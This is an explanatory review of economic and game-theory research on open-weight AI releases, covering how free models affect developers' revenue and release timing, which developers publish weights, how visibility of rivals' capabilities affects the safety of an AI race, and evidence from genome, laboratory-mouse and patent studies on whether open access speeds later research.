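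Unlike the shrinking gap, the doubling of pressure is calculated rather than measured, and it looks doubtful as a description of what happened. The 19 per cent share comes from the last quarter of the period, when the gap had already shrunk, so the calculation seems to count the same change twice. It makes more sense as an estimate of what another change of that size would do. In the theory, the "alternative" is an open-weight model that people can use at cost, but in the data it is an odd mixture of free trial versions, obscure models without test results and other small items, while many paid open-weight models count as ordinary competitors. This mixture's share fell from 27 per cent before May 2025 to 15 per cent afterwards. If the formula uses those shares and the other two numbers stay the same, pressure falls from about 0.76 to 0.42 log points a year.

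The marketplace demand estimates imply that one extra standard deviation of capability multiplies a model's share about fifteenfold. Zhang and colleagues show that under these conditions, with prices held fixed, a rival's improvement reduces both the profit from a company's model and the value of upgrading it, because an upgrade would then multiply a smaller share. This holds for any version with less than 68 per cent of the market, and no version in their data had more than 47 per cent. In the forum post's calculation, by contrast, a better free model doesn't change what an upgrade is worth unless it overtakes the company's current model.

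### Less profit from each model and more frequent releases

If models lose their value faster, each one earns less over its life, which should discourage investment. But a company may also respond by releasing new models more often, because it gives up little by replacing an old model that is worth less.

Suppose that a new model earns $100 million in its first month, that releasing it costs $100 million, and that its revenue then falls by 10 per cent a month. The company does best by replacing it every five months, which gives an average profit of about $62 million a month. If revenue falls by 30 per cent a month instead, the company does best by replacing the model every three months, and its average profit drops by over a third, to about $40 million a month.

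A free model can also reduce a new model's earnings, starting the day the new model comes out. If the new model brings in $50 million in its first month instead of $100 million, the company that made it has less reason to release a model at all.

| Revenue in first month | Fall in revenue each month | Most profitable interval between releases | Average monthly profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 10% | 5 months | $62 million |
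| $100 million | 30% | 3 months | $40 million |
| $50 million | 30% | 6 months | $8 million |

The effect of free models on how often companies release new ones therefore depends on whether free models mostly reduce revenue from existing products or also take a large part of the market for new ones. It also depends on the cost of a release. A model that earns $100 million in its first month, with revenue then falling by 30 per cent a month, can never earn more than about $333 million in total. A $400 million release would lose money at that rate but make a profit if revenue fell by only 10 per cent a month. A faster fall in revenue can thus encourage small, cheap upgrades while making a very expensive training run harder to justify.

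Zhang and colleagues estimate that a model version with a 60 per cent gross margin must reach annualised revenue of roughly three times its development cost within about a month of launch to pay for itself. For a training run costing $100 million to $1 billion, that is roughly $0.3 billion to $3 billion a year. Companies keep investing partly because one expensive training run can produce several versions, and partly because the data, methods and equipment carry over to the next run. A developer's lead in capability fades by about 40 to 50 per cent a year, much more slowly than a single version's share.

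An appendix to the same paper simulates two equal companies that decide each month whether to release a new version or let the old one age. When a release costs between 0.4 and 0.8 per cent of the market's yearly revenue, each company releases four to six times a year. They never release in the same month, and the lead changes hands eight to twelve times a year. When a release costs 4 to 6 per cent, each company releases once or twice a year. At costs between 1 and 3 per cent, the simulation produces no stable pattern.

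The companies take turns because being level with rivals is unattractive. When three companies share the lead equally, each has 27 per cent of the market. A company that gets 0.3 standard deviations ahead rises to 46 per cent, and one that falls equally far behind drops to 14 per cent. In a related calculation where companies choose how much to invest, a company 0.3 standard deviations ahead invests enough to keep pace with the frontier, while one equally far behind invests almost nothing, much like the discouraged follower in Aghion's theory.

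The simulation cannot show whether open models bring advanced AI closer, because it assumes that the research frontier advances at a fixed speed. It models only how often companies turn that research into products. If companies made six releases a year instead of four, customers would get improvements sooner, but the frontier would advance no faster. The paper also does not test how the strength of open models affects the timing of releases.

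They argue that developers in the race invest too little, and that a narrower gap between open and closed models would increase the shortfall. They reason that a better closed model benefits customers who would otherwise have used the free one, but its developer can't collect all of that benefit. As free models improve, this uncollected benefit grows relative to the profit that closed developers take from one another. The comparison includes developers' profits and customers' gains but leaves out accidents and misuse, so someone who thinks AI is already moving dangerously fast can accept the argument and still want less investment.

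### Which developers give models away

The analyses so far take the free model as given, but some developer has to decide to release it. *Why Open Source?* (Mladenovic, Courville and Gidel, 2026) treats that decision as a game in which each developer wants the largest possible lead over its best rival, or the smallest possible gap if it is behind.

Developer *i* would make progress *d*ᵢ on its own. If it opens its model, it gains a further δᵢ, because outsiders fix bugs and suggest improvements and good researchers want to join. Its rivals learn from the model too, and Δᵢⱼ is the amount that developer *j* gains when *i* opens. Writing *a*ᵢ = 1 for open and *a*ᵢ = 0 for closed, developer *i* ends up at

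μᵢ = *d*ᵢ + δᵢ*a*ᵢ + the sum of Δⱼᵢ*a*ⱼ over all the other developers,

and its payoff is μᵢ minus the highest position among its rivals. A developer gains by opening when δᵢ is larger than the resulting rise in the best rival's position. The best rival may be a different company after the release.

In an example with three developers, the leader would reach 100 on its own, the runner-up 95 and the trailing developer 70. Each would gain 4 from outsiders by opening its model. If the leader opens, the runner-up gains 8 and the trailing developer 15, because they have a lot to learn from it. If the runner-up opens, the leader gains 5 and the trailing developer 12. If the trailing developer opens, the leader gains only 1 and the runner-up 3.

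| Who opens | Leader's position | Runner-up's position | Trailing developer's position | Change in the opener's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 100 | 95 | 70 | – |
| Leader | 104 | 103 | 85 | from 5 to 1 |
| Runner-up | 105 | 99 | 82 | from −5 to −6 |
| Trailing developer | 101 | 98 | 74 | from −30 to −27 |

Of the three developers, only the trailing one gains by publishing its model weights. Once it has done so, the other two still prefer to stay closed, so none of the three would gain by changing its decision alone (a Nash equilibrium). The leader has the most to lose by publishing, because its nearest rival would learn more from the release than outsiders would contribute. The leader learns little from the trailing developer's release, so the trailing developer keeps most of the benefit.

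The trailing developer's release moves the frontier from 100 to 101 and cuts the leader's advantage over the runner-up from 5 to 3. The trailing developer doesn't care about the second effect, because it compares itself only with the leader and so loses nothing by helping the runner-up. If the leader had instead gained 3 and the runner-up 1, the leader's advantage would have grown to 7, and the trailing developer would still have gained slightly from the release.

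In the model, a developer can also open partly, for example by publishing weights and keeping the data secret. Suppose a developer at 90 has one rival at 100 that can learn nothing from it, and another at 98 that would gain 10 from full openness. Opening a fifth of the way lifts the second rival to 100, which doesn't hurt the developer because the best rival is still at 100. Opening further would put the second rival ahead of the first, and it would gain faster than the developer, so the developer stops there. Partial openness can therefore be the most profitable choice even when full openness would be a mistake.

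Other theories explain partial openness by its effect on revenue. *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) analyzes one company that makes a general model and another that adapts it for a particular use. The maker keeps a very good model closed because it can earn plenty from subscriptions. If the model is weak, the maker may earn more by opening it partly, so that the other company can improve it and the two can share the revenue. This theory fits Google's habit of publishing weaker models while selling access to its best ones, and OpenAI's decision to publish gpt-oss while keeping its leading models closed.

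*The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) models a developer that later faces a competitor. Openness helps customers adapt the developer's model now but makes it easier for them to switch when the competitor arrives, while their experience with the first model gives them a reason to stay. If that experience has little effect, the developer opens fully and charges a high fee before the competitor arrives. If it has a larger effect, the developer restricts openness to keep customers from leaving. If it has a very large effect, the developer cuts its fee to build up customers' experience and can be more open again.

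A law requiring full openness can backfire in that last case. The developer gives up on keeping its customers and raises its fee, so they may do less with the model than before. Openness therefore may not automatically increase outside research, because developers can change their prices in response. They can still charge for hosting a model after publishing its weights, as Alibaba does with its Qwen models. But Xu and colleagues hold the quality of the underlying model fixed, so their theory doesn't cover whether anyone would invest more or less in training a better one.

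Some evidence suggests that leading developers keep their models closed. Among major releases, Habibi found that developers whose model led the best open model by ten points on a 100-point test were 10 to 11 percentage points less likely to open it. He also found that large technology companies were more willing to open models than other for-profit firms. He attributes this to their having many products that would benefit from faster progress, whereas a small firm needs revenue from selling access. That explanation fits Meta's early Llama releases better than it fits DeepSeek or Moonshot, which have no comparable range of products. The idea that developers open their models when they are behind fits those two better.

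Mladenovic and colleagues' theory can't show whether releases speed up AI, because it assumes that they do. It treats outsiders' contributions as positive and adds rivals' learning to them, so total progress rises whenever anyone opens a model. It also assumes that each developer's own progress stays the same however much revenue it loses to a free model, which excludes the loss of investment that the forum post was about. The theory is useful for predicting who will open a model, but measuring the value of a release requires other research.

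*Competing for the Future of AI* (Jamison and Yu, 2026) tracks 95 open-weight models from five companies on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, between July 2023 and October 2025. Jamison and Yu estimate that the immediate benefits of openness cover less than half its costs to the developer, and infer that companies open their models because they expect to learn things that will improve the next one. This inference assumes that companies weigh costs and benefits correctly. They also assume some of the costs, including one that rises steeply as a model approaches the frontier.

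Jamison and Yu's direct estimate of the learning effect is more informative. When a hundred more outside developers had built on a model, the company's next model scored about 0.05 higher on a scale from 0 to 1. The average model in that part of the data had about 24 such developers, which corresponds to a gain of roughly 0.012, less than a tenth of the standard deviation in model quality. The estimate rests on 62 pairs of successive models, and it may be too high because a company that attracts many outside developers may be improving quickly for other reasons. It also covers only what the releasing company gains. The leader's margin depends on how much its closest rival learns from the same release, which Jamison and Yu did not estimate.

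## Game-theory models of whether knowing a rival's position calms a race

Open releases could calm a race by showing developers how advanced their rivals are. A developer that can't see this has to guess, and if it thinks coming second would be a disaster, it will assume its rivals are right behind it and hurry. Its rivals reason the same way, so each developer overestimates the others and hurries more than it needs to. If they could see each other's progress, the leader would know how much time it could spend on safety, and developers that had agreed to slow down could check that the others were doing so.

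A country that overestimates its rival may put too much into capability, as Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) point out in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*. The usual example is American fears of a German atomic bomb. Checking on rivals has also become a practical matter. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) recount in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* that Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, called in September 2026 for slower development so that safety research could catch up, and that Altman, Hassabis and Musk soon supported the idea. Each could still fear that his company would slow down and the others wouldn't.

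Bostrom, however, wrote that openness about capabilities could make racing worse in some models. One such model is his own.

### A race between teams that can skimp on safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

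A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. At *e* = 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Since precautions never set a team back by more than one point, ability usually decides the race when *μ* is large, and willingness to take risks does when *μ* is small.

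Armstrong and his co-authors compare three settings. With no information, a team doesn't know anyone's capability, even its own. They thought this was close to the real situation in 2013, when organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. With private information, each team knows only its own capability, and with public information, each team knows the capability of every team.

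Suppose two teams have *e* = 1 and *μ* = 2. With no information, both choose the same safety level, so each wins half the time. A team that reduces its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/*μ*, which is ε/2. It also adds ε to the chance of disaster in the half of cases it would have won anyway, a loss of ε/2 that cancels the gain. Neither team gains by reducing safety, so both take every precaution and the risk is zero.

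With private information, a strong team expects to win and can be careful, while a weak team has to take risks. Each of *n* teams chooses a safety level of *s* = *c*/(*en* − *e* + 1), up to a maximum of 1, where *c* is its capability. Here, with two teams and *e* = 1, *s* is *c*/2, so a team with a capability of 1.5 chooses a safety level of 0.75. The average risk over all possible pairs of teams is 33 per cent.

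With public information, the leader's safety depends only on the gap Δ between it and the second team: *s* = Δ/*e*, again up to 1. The two cases that matter most are a near-tie and a large lead:

- If the leader's capability is 1.5 and its rival's is 1.2, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3. That gives it a score of 1.2, which the rival could only match by abandoning all precautions. The risk of disaster is 70 per cent, compared with 25 per cent if the leader had known only its own capability.
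- If the rival's capability is 0.4, the leader can take every precaution and still win. The risk falls from 25 per cent to zero.

With *μ* = 2, three quarters of random pairs of teams are close enough to make the leader cut corners, and the average risk is 42 per cent. The table gives the risk for several other combinations.

| Teams | Enmity | *μ* | No information | Private information | Public information |
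|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 5 | 0% | 3% | 10% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 5 | 0% | 1% | 22% |

These percentages are only good for comparisons, since nobody knows the values of *e* or *μ* for real companies. Armstrong and colleagues concluded that more information makes a race more dangerous. Both private and public information are more dangerous than no information, but the third row shows that public information can be safer than private information when enmity is low. Developers now know a good deal about their own abilities, so the useful comparison is between private and public information.

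More teams make the race riskier in most cases, and in every case under public information, because the top two of five teams are usually closer in capability than two teams picked at random. The exception is private information with a large *μ*, where only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one. This exception offers little reassurance if the extra teams exist because of published weights. The model draws each team's capability independently, but newcomers that start from the same weights would probably have similar capabilities.

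### When luck matters

In Armstrong's model the team with the higher score always wins, however small the difference. Emery-Xu and colleagues add luck. They write *k* for a country's capability minus its safety, and the probability that country 1 beats country 2 is

e^(*mk*₁) / (e^(*mk*₁) + e^(*mk*₂)),

where e is the mathematical constant and *m* is the decisiveness of the race. At *m* = 0 the race is a coin toss. At *m* = 6, a country that is 0.1 ahead wins 65 per cent of the time, and one that is 0.5 ahead wins 95 per cent of the time. As *m* grows without limit, the model turns into Armstrong's.

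With *μ* = 1.44 and an enmity of 0.9, public information is riskier than private information when *m* is above 6 and safer when *m* is below 6. Luck affects behaviour more when capabilities are public, because the danger then comes from closely matched rivals, who cut corners when a tiny advantage would decide the race. Once luck plays a part, a tiny advantage is worth much less, and these rivals quickly become more careful. When capabilities are private, much of the danger comes from weak countries that take risks whoever their rival is, and a little more luck barely changes their behaviour.

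A decisiveness of 6 is already high, since a country that dropped all precautions would win 99.8 per cent of the time against an equally able rival that kept all of its own. Disclosure therefore lowers average risk over a wide range of races in this model, including ones where recklessness nearly always wins. In more decisive races, disclosure doesn't necessarily raise risk by much. With the same *μ* and enmity, Armstrong's formulas for a race without luck give a risk of about 49 per cent with or without disclosure. Disclosure clearly raises risk only when *μ* or enmity is higher too, as in the first row of the table.

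Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be low in new fields, where nobody knows which approach will work, and high in the last stages of a project. Public knowledge of capabilities would then calm a race early on and be dangerous near the end. In 2023 they cited experts who thought human-level AI was decades away. Anyone who expects it within a few years has more reason to worry about the late-stage danger.

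In another version of the model, the loser can also cause a disaster, for instance by testing its own system. If the winner and loser contribute equally to the risk, enmity is 0.9 and nobody has any information, each country chooses a safety level 45 per cent lower than if only the winner's precautions counted (unless it would have been completely safe anyway). Each country gains less from its own precautions when the outcome also depends on someone else's. Publishing weights probably makes the outcome depend more on other people's precautions, since it lets more organisations run and modify a powerful system.

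In both models, revealing a large lead makes the race safer, which may be too optimistic. Emery-Xu and his co-authors cite an earlier model by Stafford and others in which a larger gap lowers the risk if enmity is low but raises it if enmity is high. Someone who dreads a rival's victory may gamble more the further behind they are. In that case, published weights that helped the laggard catch up could make the race safer. With milder rivals, they could make it more dangerous. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) concludes that when competitors are only moderately hostile, or the laggard isn't very capable, the laggard avoids using a risky technology unless it catches up.

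A little experimental evidence suggests that being behind makes people reckless. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), human players chose between safe and unsafe development, and their choices depended on their position in the race and on what had happened in earlier rounds. With both taken into account, players' attitudes to risk didn't significantly predict how unsafe they were. These were exploratory analyses of an artificial game, and the models also predict that players will cut corners when they fall slightly behind. Still, the result counts against assuming that players will calm down when they see they are losing.

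### Checking that rivals have slowed down

In these models, each side chooses only once. Real developers can watch each other and respond, so visibility might matter most as a way of catching cheats. Fudenberg and Koh model this with two firms that can change their speed of development at any time, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). Knowledge of how to make AI safe advances at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1. Whenever the more advanced firm's technology is ahead of that knowledge, there is some chance of a disaster that would end both firms' profits. Unless that happens, a firm's profit grows at a rate *α* as its own capability increases and shrinks at a smaller rate *β* as its rival's capability increases.

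The firms could both move at speed *g*, which Fudenberg and Koh call pacing. Whether pacing can last depends on how dangerous racing is. If the effective rate of disaster is below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), the extra growth from racing is worth the risk and pacing can't last. If it is above (1 − *g*)*α*, pacing can last and permanent racing can't. In between, either can last, depending on what each firm expects of the other. With *α* = 2, *β* = 1 and *g* = 0.5, the two thresholds are 0.5 and 1.

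The game then adds a fixed delay before a new AI model earns money, creates risk and becomes visible to the rival, so a firm can race in secret and build up a lead before the other firm notices and starts racing too. Suppose the rate of disaster is a constant 0.9 and the firms discount future profits at a rate of 3. Relative to a firm's profits at the start, keeping to the safe pace is worth 0.400, while racing is worth 0.345 if the rival notices at once and 0.417 if it never notices. The firm therefore races only if it can hide for longer than about 0.61 of the game's time units, which can't sensibly be converted into months.

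This supports the case for visibility, but only for moderate risks. If the danger is small, the firms race however well they can see each other, and if it is large enough, they can sustain pacing without seeing each other at all. Visibility also makes restraint possible but doesn't guarantee it, because if each firm expects the other to race, both will race whatever the delay.

Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms commit to revealing their internal progress before they deploy anything, perhaps through an "embedded evaluator" from METR, an independent organisation that assesses AI models. Published weights are a poor substitute because they show only what a developer had finished by the release date, and a rival that suspects cheating needs to know what the developer is training now.

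### What a release of weights shows rivals

Published weights are unusually trustworthy evidence of what a developer can do. A company can choose flattering tests or exaggerate its results, but anyone with enough hardware can run a published model and test it themselves. Rivals can then tell that the developer was at least that capable when it finished the model.

A frightened rival wants to know that the developer has nothing better than the model it released. No release can prove that, but the rival can make a good guess if the developer has a habit of publishing its best model as soon as it is ready. Some Chinese companies have roughly that reputation. By contrast, rivals learned very little about OpenAI's closed models from its release of gpt-oss.

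In Mladenovic and colleagues' theory, trailing developers gain the most from opening their models. This suggests that this information will flow mostly from followers to leaders, so leaders will learn how close their followers are without revealing anything new about themselves. The game-theory models above don't cover this case, because they assume that all developers are equally informed about one another. A leader that sees only distant followers may relax, but the followers still face the original problem of having to guess the leader's position.

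Developers also have other ways to reveal what their models can do:

| What the developer provides | What a rival learns | What a rival can take |
|---|---|---|
| Test scores | How well the model did on tests the developer chose | Only the knowledge that the result is possible |
| Paid access to the model | How well it does on the rival's own tests | Answers to use for distillation, until the developer blocks the account |
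| A system card (the developer's report on its own safety and capability tests) | The developer's account of the model's abilities and dangers | Perhaps some hints about methods |
| An outside assessment | An independent opinion, which may cover unreleased models | Very little, if the assessors keep technical details confidential |
| Published weights | How well the model does on any test, and how it is built | The model itself, permanently |

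The last column matters because the game-theory models assume that sharing information leaves everyone's capability unchanged. In the earlier example, the leader has a capability of 1.5 and the rival has 0.4. If the leader lets an outside assessor confirm its position, both sides see a gap of 1.1 and the leader can be completely safe. If it publishes its weights instead and they lift the rival to 1.2, both sides see a gap of 0.3 and the risk of disaster is 70 per cent. A trailing developer's release does less damage because the leader learns that developer's position without giving anything away, although other followers may use the weights to get closer to the leader.

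Publishing weights also takes away something the leader could trade for a laggard's restraint. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) analyses a pact in which the laggard agrees not to pursue a dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The leader has to be able to withhold those discoveries if the laggard breaks the pact, which it can't do with weights that anyone can download.

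Revealing a capability can still spur rivals, however, even if the weights are withheld. On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software, and that the company was restricting access while it helped defenders fix them. Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, notes that competitors also learn from such a warning that somebody has built a model good enough to find the vulnerabilities. There is no public evidence that this announcement changed OpenAI's plans. But Ding cites OpenAI's report that it started a project on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question in mathematics, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere. If a rumour is enough to redirect a leading company, withholding weights won't stop rivals from reacting.

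In Ding's model, a laboratory that has found a hazard decides whether to publish the evidence, and a rival then decides whether to speed up. Suppose 70 per cent of the laboratories that find a hazard have also made an important advance, and the rival speeds up only if it thinks the chance of an advance is at least 50 per cent. If every laboratory published, the rival would speed up every time. But laboratories with an advance publish less often because they lose more when the rival speeds up. Suppose any laboratory that publishes gains 4.5 points from getting the hazard fixed and loses a random amount between 0 and 12. If the rival speeds up, an advanced laboratory loses another 6 points and any other laboratory loses another 2. Advanced laboratories then publish 12.5 per cent of the time and the others 29 per cent. After a warning, the chance of an advance is exactly 50 per cent, which leaves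 the rival undecided, and it speeds up half the time.

If the lead is too big to catch, the effect reverses and news of progress discourages the rival. The older models have the same split between close contests and runaway leads. In Ding's model, the developers with the most valuable leads are also the most likely to keep quiet, so voluntary disclosure reveals least about the developers that rivals most want to know about.

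### Whether the payoffs are those of an arms race

The argument so far rests on the assumption that winning the race is worthwhile. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) shows that AI development may or may not be a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, even though both would prefer that neither raced. People who call AI an arms race usually have this game in mind. In the paper's model, two countries choose between careful and accelerated development. The first to build AGI gets *A* and the other gets *B*. If either accelerates, both lose *c*, which represents the added risk of catastrophe. A careful country facing an accelerating one builds AGI first with probability *x*, which is less than a half.

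Suppose *A* is 100, *B* is 20 and *x* is 0.3. The table gives one country's expected payoff for two values of the shared cost.

| What the countries do | Payoff if the shared cost is 10 | Payoff if the shared cost is 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Both are careful | 60 | 60 |
| This country alone accelerates | 66 | 56 |
| Both accelerate | 50 | 40 |
| The other country alone accelerates | 34 | 24 |

If the cost *c* is 10, accelerating is better whatever the other country does. If *c* is 20, accelerating is better only if the other country accelerates too, so two careful countries would both stay careful. Game theorists call this second case a coordination game or a stag hunt. The change comes when *c* exceeds (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*), which is 16 here.

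*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 forum post, argues that the second situation is the realistic one. In its model, winning the race is worth *W* and losing control of the AI is a loss of *D*. A country whose rival has stopped should stop too if the probability of losing control is more than *W*/(*W* + *D*). This threshold is 10 per cent if losing control is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1 per cent if it is 99 times as bad. According to the post, Amodei and Musk have both given estimates of 10 per cent or more. *The Selfish Moratorium*, a summary of a 2026 paper by Roussel and colleagues, likewise finds that a moratorium can be in a country's own interest.

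The threshold depends heavily on whose valuation is used. One commenter on the forum post observed that a leader who expects advanced AI to cure ageing might see winning as the difference between dying and living more or less forever. In a 2023 essay for Time, Katja Grace of AI Impacts made the related point that a developer's payoffs can differ from society's.

Others think an agreement would fail even if both sides wanted one. The forum post quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who expects any arms-control deal to be unstable because "being months behind on AGI could mean being permanently left behind". It also quotes the writer Hunter Ash, who argues that a country can own nuclear weapons without using them but cannot build AGI without using it. A country whose rival built AGI in secret, and kept control of it, would have no way to retaliate.

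The post replies that the threshold doesn't depend on how bad it is to lose. This is correct for a country that is certain its rival has stopped, but few countries would be certain. Suppose the chance of losing control is 20 per cent, winning is worth 1 and losing control is worth −9. If losing the race is worth −1, a country does better to stop if it thinks there is less than about a 56 per cent chance that its rival is secretly building. If losing the race is worth −3, that figure falls to about 38 per cent. So Ash's worry doesn't turn the game back into a prisoner's dilemma, but it does mean a country needs much more reassurance before it stops.

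In a one-off prisoner's dilemma, seeing that a rival has stopped doesn't help, because racing is still the better choice. In a stag hunt, each side needs only reassurance that the other will cooperate, and Abraham and colleagues argue that cooperation would need ways to share information and verify commitments. The case for letting rivals see each other's position is therefore stronger if AI isn't a prisoner's dilemma. But to be reassured, a nervous country needs to see its rival's data centres and unfinished models, which published weights don't show.

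Publishing weights could still help by serving as the promise to share that Bostrom described. If both countries trusted the winner to publish its AGI, coming second would be less of a loss. Raising *B* from 20 to 60 in the example lowers the threshold from 16 to 8, so a shared cost of 10 would be enough to make caution stable.

People who fear that openness tightens the race also have to adjust their argument. If rushing is against everyone's interests, a smaller gap between developers isn't in itself a reason to rush. Extra competitors are still a problem, because the others must trust or inspect each one, and because developers may race even when it's against their interests. In *AI as a Trojan horse race*, Grace (2026) compares such developers to cities that each hurry to drag a wooden horse through their gates before their enemies can, without knowing whether it holds treasure or soldiers.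 She objects that talk of a race serves to excuse large risks to other people and to dismiss coordination as hopeless. Releasing a strong open model could encourage that kind of talk whether or not the race is worth winning.

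## Evidence from other fields on publication and secrecy

Nobody can observe how AI would have developed over the past few years without open releases. In other fields, companies and governments have sometimes changed access to one set of research materials but not to similar ones, so economists can compare the two. Five such studies bear on whether open access speeds up later work. It is much harder to test how rivals react to news of each other's progress, or to a lack of news. The evidence on that question comes from single episodes, two of them from the history of nuclear weapons.

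### Whether access increases later work

The sequencing of the human genome comes closest to a clean experiment. The Human Genome Project, a public effort that began in 1990, later required its laboratories to post their data online within 24 hours. Celera, a private firm, started sequencing in 1999 and published its own draft in 2001. Academics could use Celera's data for non-commercial research, but drug companies paid $5 million to $15 million a year for it, and anyone who wanted to sell a resulting product had to negotiate a licence. These terms resemble those of a closed AI company that sells access to its model. Celera's terms stopped applying to each gene when the public project sequenced it too, in 2002 or 2003.

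*Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation* (Williams, 2010) compared the 1,682 genes that Celera held in this way with other genes first sequenced in the same year. By 2009, the average Celera gene had 1.2 papers linking it to a disease or other trait, compared with 2.1 for the average gene in the other group. Laboratories offered diagnostic tests based on 3 per cent of the Celera genes and 5.4 per cent of the others. Part of this difference arose because the public project had targeted medically important genes first, leaving Celera with less promising ones. After allowing for how much scientists had written about each gene before 2001, Williams estimated the loss from restricted access at 20 to 30 per cent.

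She also compared Celera's genes with one another. The public project re-sequenced 1,047 of them in 2002 and 635 in 2003, and she found no sign that it chose the more promising ones first. Scientists learned more about the 2002 genes, which became free a year earlier.

A study of laboratory mice gives a similar figure. DuPont controlled the patents on two ways of engineering mice: Cre-lox, which switches a gene on or off in a chosen tissue, and Onco, which makes mice prone to cancer. According to the American Economic Association's *Do intellectual property protections close off new research avenues?* (2016), researchers had to buy costly licences and report to DuPont every year. In 1998 and 1999, DuPont and the US National Institutes of Health agreed to replace these requirements with a one-page form and a small fee.

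Murray, Aghion and colleagues (2009), in *Of Mice and Academics*, tracked citations to the papers that first described 130 of these mice. The comparison group was 2,041 mice made by other methods or born with natural mutations, which were no easier to get after the agreements than before. Relative to that group, yearly citations to the freed mice rose by 30 per cent once researchers had time to respond. The increase was 22 per cent in the first three years and 43 per cent after that. Aghion (2016), in the lecture slides *Économie de la science*, reports no significant trend of the freed mice gaining on the others before the agreements. When the calculation allows for different trends, the immediate increase is about 15 per cent, and it then grows by about 5 per cent a year.

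The largest release of technology in these studies came in 1956, when the Bell System, the American telephone monopoly, settled an antitrust case by agreeing to license all 7,820 of its existing patents without charge. More than half of the patents were in fields other than telecommunications. *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2017) found that other companies' citations to these patents rose by 17 per cent over the next five years, or about 1,000 extra citations, one for every eight patents. The published version (2020) used closely matched patents from other owners as the comparison.

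Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, studied a change in the opposite direction. During the Second World War, the US patent office ordered inventors to keep more than 11,000 patent applications secret, and it lifted nearly all the orders in November 1945. Officials had selected important inventions, which eventually received more than one and a half times as many citations as typical patents of the same kind and year. Gross therefore compared the secret patents with each other, according to how long they were kept secret. An application filed in 1940 could stay secret for five years, while one filed in 1945 was secret for only a few months. ITIF's *Fact of the Week* (2019), a think tank's note on an earlier version of the study, reports that secret patents filed in 1945 were cited 15 per cent more than those filed in 1940. Gross attributes the older patents' fewer citations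 to a missing generation of follow-on inventions.

The exception is Sampat and Williams (2019), *How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation?*, which studies gene patents, the same field as Williams's work on Celera. It compared genes in successful patent applications with genes in unsuccessful ones. Genes that were later patented were already more valuable, so a crude comparison would have made patents look good for research. After accounting for this, Sampat and Williams found that gene patents had, on average, no important effect on later research or commercial investment.

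One likely reason for the difference is that anyone could read a patented gene's sequence, while Celera restricted access to the data itself. That can't be the whole explanation, because Bell's patents were public too and opening them still helped. How strictly owners enforce their rights probably also matters. The null result is a reason not to assume that every legal restriction holds research back. It is stronger evidence against the importance of licence terms on published weights than against the importance of publishing them, because a developer that keeps its weights private withholds the weights themselves.

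### Who does the additional work

Most of the extra research came from newcomers. After the mouse agreements, citations by senior scientists who had never cited a particular mouse before rose by 38 per cent. Citations by those who had cited it before rose by 13 per cent, too little to rule out chance. The research also spread to new subjects. The number of new keywords attached to the citing papers rose by 26 per cent, while the number of old ones, if anything, fell slightly. Bell's patents show the same pattern. Start-ups and individual inventors cited them 32 per cent more, and large, old companies only about 6 per cent more. Watzinger and colleagues suggest that large companies had already been able to bargain for licences.

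If AI works the same way, published weights will help people who could never have trained such a model the most, and the leader's closest rivals, who can train their own, the least. That would add developers at the back of the race without changing the leader's margin much. But newcomers don't always stay at the back. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, credited the case against Bell with letting the commercial semiconductor industry start, and traced the beginnings of Silicon Valley to people who left Bell Labs to set up their own firms.

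Unlike in other industries, freeing Bell's patents produced no increase in inventions in telecommunications, the market the government had wanted to open. Bell's manufacturing arm made more than 90 per cent of the country's telephone equipment and sold it to Bell's own operating companies, which refused to connect anyone else's telephones. A competitor could use the technology for free but had hardly anyone to sell to. Customers can switch between AI models far more easily, so a company with free weights is more likely to lack chips than possible buyers, but a lack of chips could have much the same effect on the race.

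Before the agreement, scientists could get Onco mice, at some legal risk if their work led to a product, but Cre-lox mice were very hard to get at all. After it, citations rose by 27 per cent for Onco mice, with the increase in applied journals, and by 47 per cent for Cre-lox mice, with the increase in basic research journals. A researcher who already pays to use a closed model is closer to the position of scientists who used Onco mice. By this analogy, publishing the weights should make more difference to research that paid access doesn't allow, such as studying what happens inside a model, than to building applications.

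### More work or an earlier breakthrough

All of these studies measure later work by counting papers, patents, tests or citations. None of them measures when the next major advance arrived, or whether it would have come later without the change in access. Inferring an effect on the timing of major advances from these counts requires several further assumptions.

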